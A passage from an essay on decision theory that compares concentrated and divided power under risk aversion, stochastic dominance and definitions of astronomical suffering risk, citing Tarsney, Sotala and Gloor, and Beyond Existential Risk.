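Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that uncertainty about the rest of the universe can force even a very cautious bystander to make almost the same choices as a risk-neutral one. The argument uses *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Nearly all decision theories, including Buchak's, forbid choosing a dominated option.

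Tarsney's example is Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, who must choose between 100 more years of happy life and a 10% chance of 1,500 years. The gamble averages 150 years, but he could reasonably take the certain 100. Now suppose a magic box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of happy years, usually in the thousands. The 100 years are no longer guaranteed. For any final total, the gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching it, so he no longer has a reason to refuse.

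For someone who cares about all suffering and happiness, the rest of the universe acts like the box. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the value of everything else lies within 7H of some central estimate, and more extreme values become exponentially less likely. If she respects stochastic dominance, she must then prefer a sole ruler with a 10% chance of being cruel to ten rulers who each have more than about a 10.4% chance, however much she dislikes risk. This threshold rises to about 15% if the uncertainty is ten times narrower and falls to 10.04% if it is ten times wider.

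If the lottery and the division have exactly the same finite expected suffering, neither can dominate the other, however much background uncertainty there is, because dominance requires a strictly better average. A cautious person may still choose the division, but by Tarsney's argument her caution is then close to a tie-breaker. It would rarely matter in practice, because two real arrangements will almost never have exactly the same expected suffering.

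That result requires uncertainty that is wide compared with H, which could be enormous. If the sole ruler would control every galaxy that humanity can reach, the uncertainty has to come from elsewhere. Tarsney cites an estimate that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times the size of the observable part, and notes that its size has no known upper limit. The regions beyond the observable part provide the necessary uncertainty only if they may contain many sentient beings.

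The background must also be independent of the choice and its outcome. Doubt about whether digital minds can suffer, for example, would violate this condition because it would affect both the suffering a cruel ruler causes and the suffering elsewhere. The argument is weaker when the choice depends on a tiny chance of an enormous outcome. In one of Tarsney's examples, a gamble is better on average once its chance of success exceeds 0.025%, but it becomes dominant only above about 0.3%.

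Strange as it may seem, distant galaxies can affect a decision about rulers on Earth if we care about how well things turn out and not about the difference we make. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that we ought ultimately to care in this way. Someone who cares only about the difference she makes can ignore the background and remain as cautious as before.

The same background creates a problem for people who are neutral about risk. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence supports a probability distribution for humanity's future so spread out that its expected value is undefined. If so, people who rank options only by expected total value can never call one real option better than another. The expected suffering that a particular ruler would add may still be well defined, but comparing whole futures would require more than expected value.

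### How much one victim suffers

Many people give special weight to suffering above some threshold of intensity. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes the beliefs that nothing can counterbalance torture-level suffering and that no number of minor pains can add up to something worse than a moment of torture. It also discusses prioritarianism, which holds that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is.

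None of these views by itself gives a reason to prefer less variance. If a cruel ruler would torture everyone within reach, the expected number of torture victims is the same under one ruler as under ten. Giving each victim a thousand times the weight of someone in milder pain multiplies both totals by a thousand, so they stay equal.

An intensity threshold affects the choice only if one also refuses to add up victims. Someone who wants above all to minimise the chance that *anyone* is ever tortured will prefer the sole ruler, because that chance is 10% instead of 65%. Intensity could also matter if only a ruler of the whole world had the resources for the worst tortures, but that would change expected suffering itself.

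### What counts as a suffering risk?

A definition can introduce a threshold for total suffering without anyone arguing for it. Sotala and Gloor count something as a suffering risk only if it could lead to severe suffering "on an astronomical scale", far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. The definition works well for picking out a subject of study. It becomes misleading if people try to minimise the probability of such an outcome, because that goal gives no weight to totals just below the threshold and the same weight to every total above it.

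Suppose the line is at a hundred times Earth's past suffering. In every row below, the sole ruler has a 10% chance of crossing it.

| H, as a multiple of Earth's past suffering | Share of H needed to cross the line | Chance that ten rulers cross it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 500 | 0.2 | 26% |
| 1,000 or more | 0.1 or less | 65% |

If the rulers and their chance of cruelty stay the same, dividing power almost eliminates suffering risks in the first row and makes them more than six times as likely in the last. The last row fits the futures Sotala and Gloor have in mind. They cite estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. At that scale, even a small fraction of the population could suffer more than everyone in history.

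Sotala and Gloor also define a *net suffering outcome*, in which more people have predominantly unhappy lives than predominantly happy ones. If everyone under a cruel ruler is miserable and everyone else is happy, this happens only when cruel rulers control more than half the world. The chance is 10% with a sole ruler and about 0.015% with ten. In a cosmic future, division therefore makes an astronomical amount of suffering more likely and a net suffering outcome far less likely. Anyone who says that division raises or lowers "the risk of astronomical suffering" needs to specify which outcome they mean and how much suffering they expect if it happens.

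### All-or-nothing futures

A similar problem arises when people sort futures into good ones and catastrophes. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects *Dichotomy*, its name for the view that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some particular very high value. If that view were true, altruists could concentrate on reducing the chance of a future with close to zero value. One of the paper's objections is that different groups may end up controlling different territories in space. Even if only one group makes the best use of its resources, the future could then have anything from about 0% to 100% of its possible value, depending on how much that group controls.

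This is the proportional model applied to good uses of resources. It explains why dividing resources produces intermediate outcomes, but doesn't imply that those outcomes are better on average than a gamble on one ruler. The paper suggests advocating distributed power in the institutions likely to govern artificial general intelligence, so that no single country or company dominates. The model can't support that recommendation without some further reason to expect better values or behaviour.

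Some people think even a modest civilisation could be nearly as good as the best possible future. On that view, one decent region might be enough, and ten independent rulers make at least one decent region almost certain. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this reasoning holds only if the other regions don't produce bad things. If they do, and there is no limit to how bad things can get, the future as a whole probably has negative value. With ten rulers, there is a 65% chance that at least one region contains deliberate cruelty, and the good region may not be able to make up for it.

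The paper also divides the effect of an action into two parts. *Existential impact* comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, and *trajectory impact* comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. If catastrophe means that cruel rulers control the entire world, moving from one ruler to ten lowers its probability from 10% to almost zero, which reduces expected suffering by 0.1H. But the average suffering in worlds without a catastrophe rises from zero to 0.1H, which cancels the reduction. Someone who tried only to prevent catastrophes would see a large benefit in division and miss the equal increase in suffering. If the same person counted any cruel region as a catastrophe, they would choose the sole ruler.
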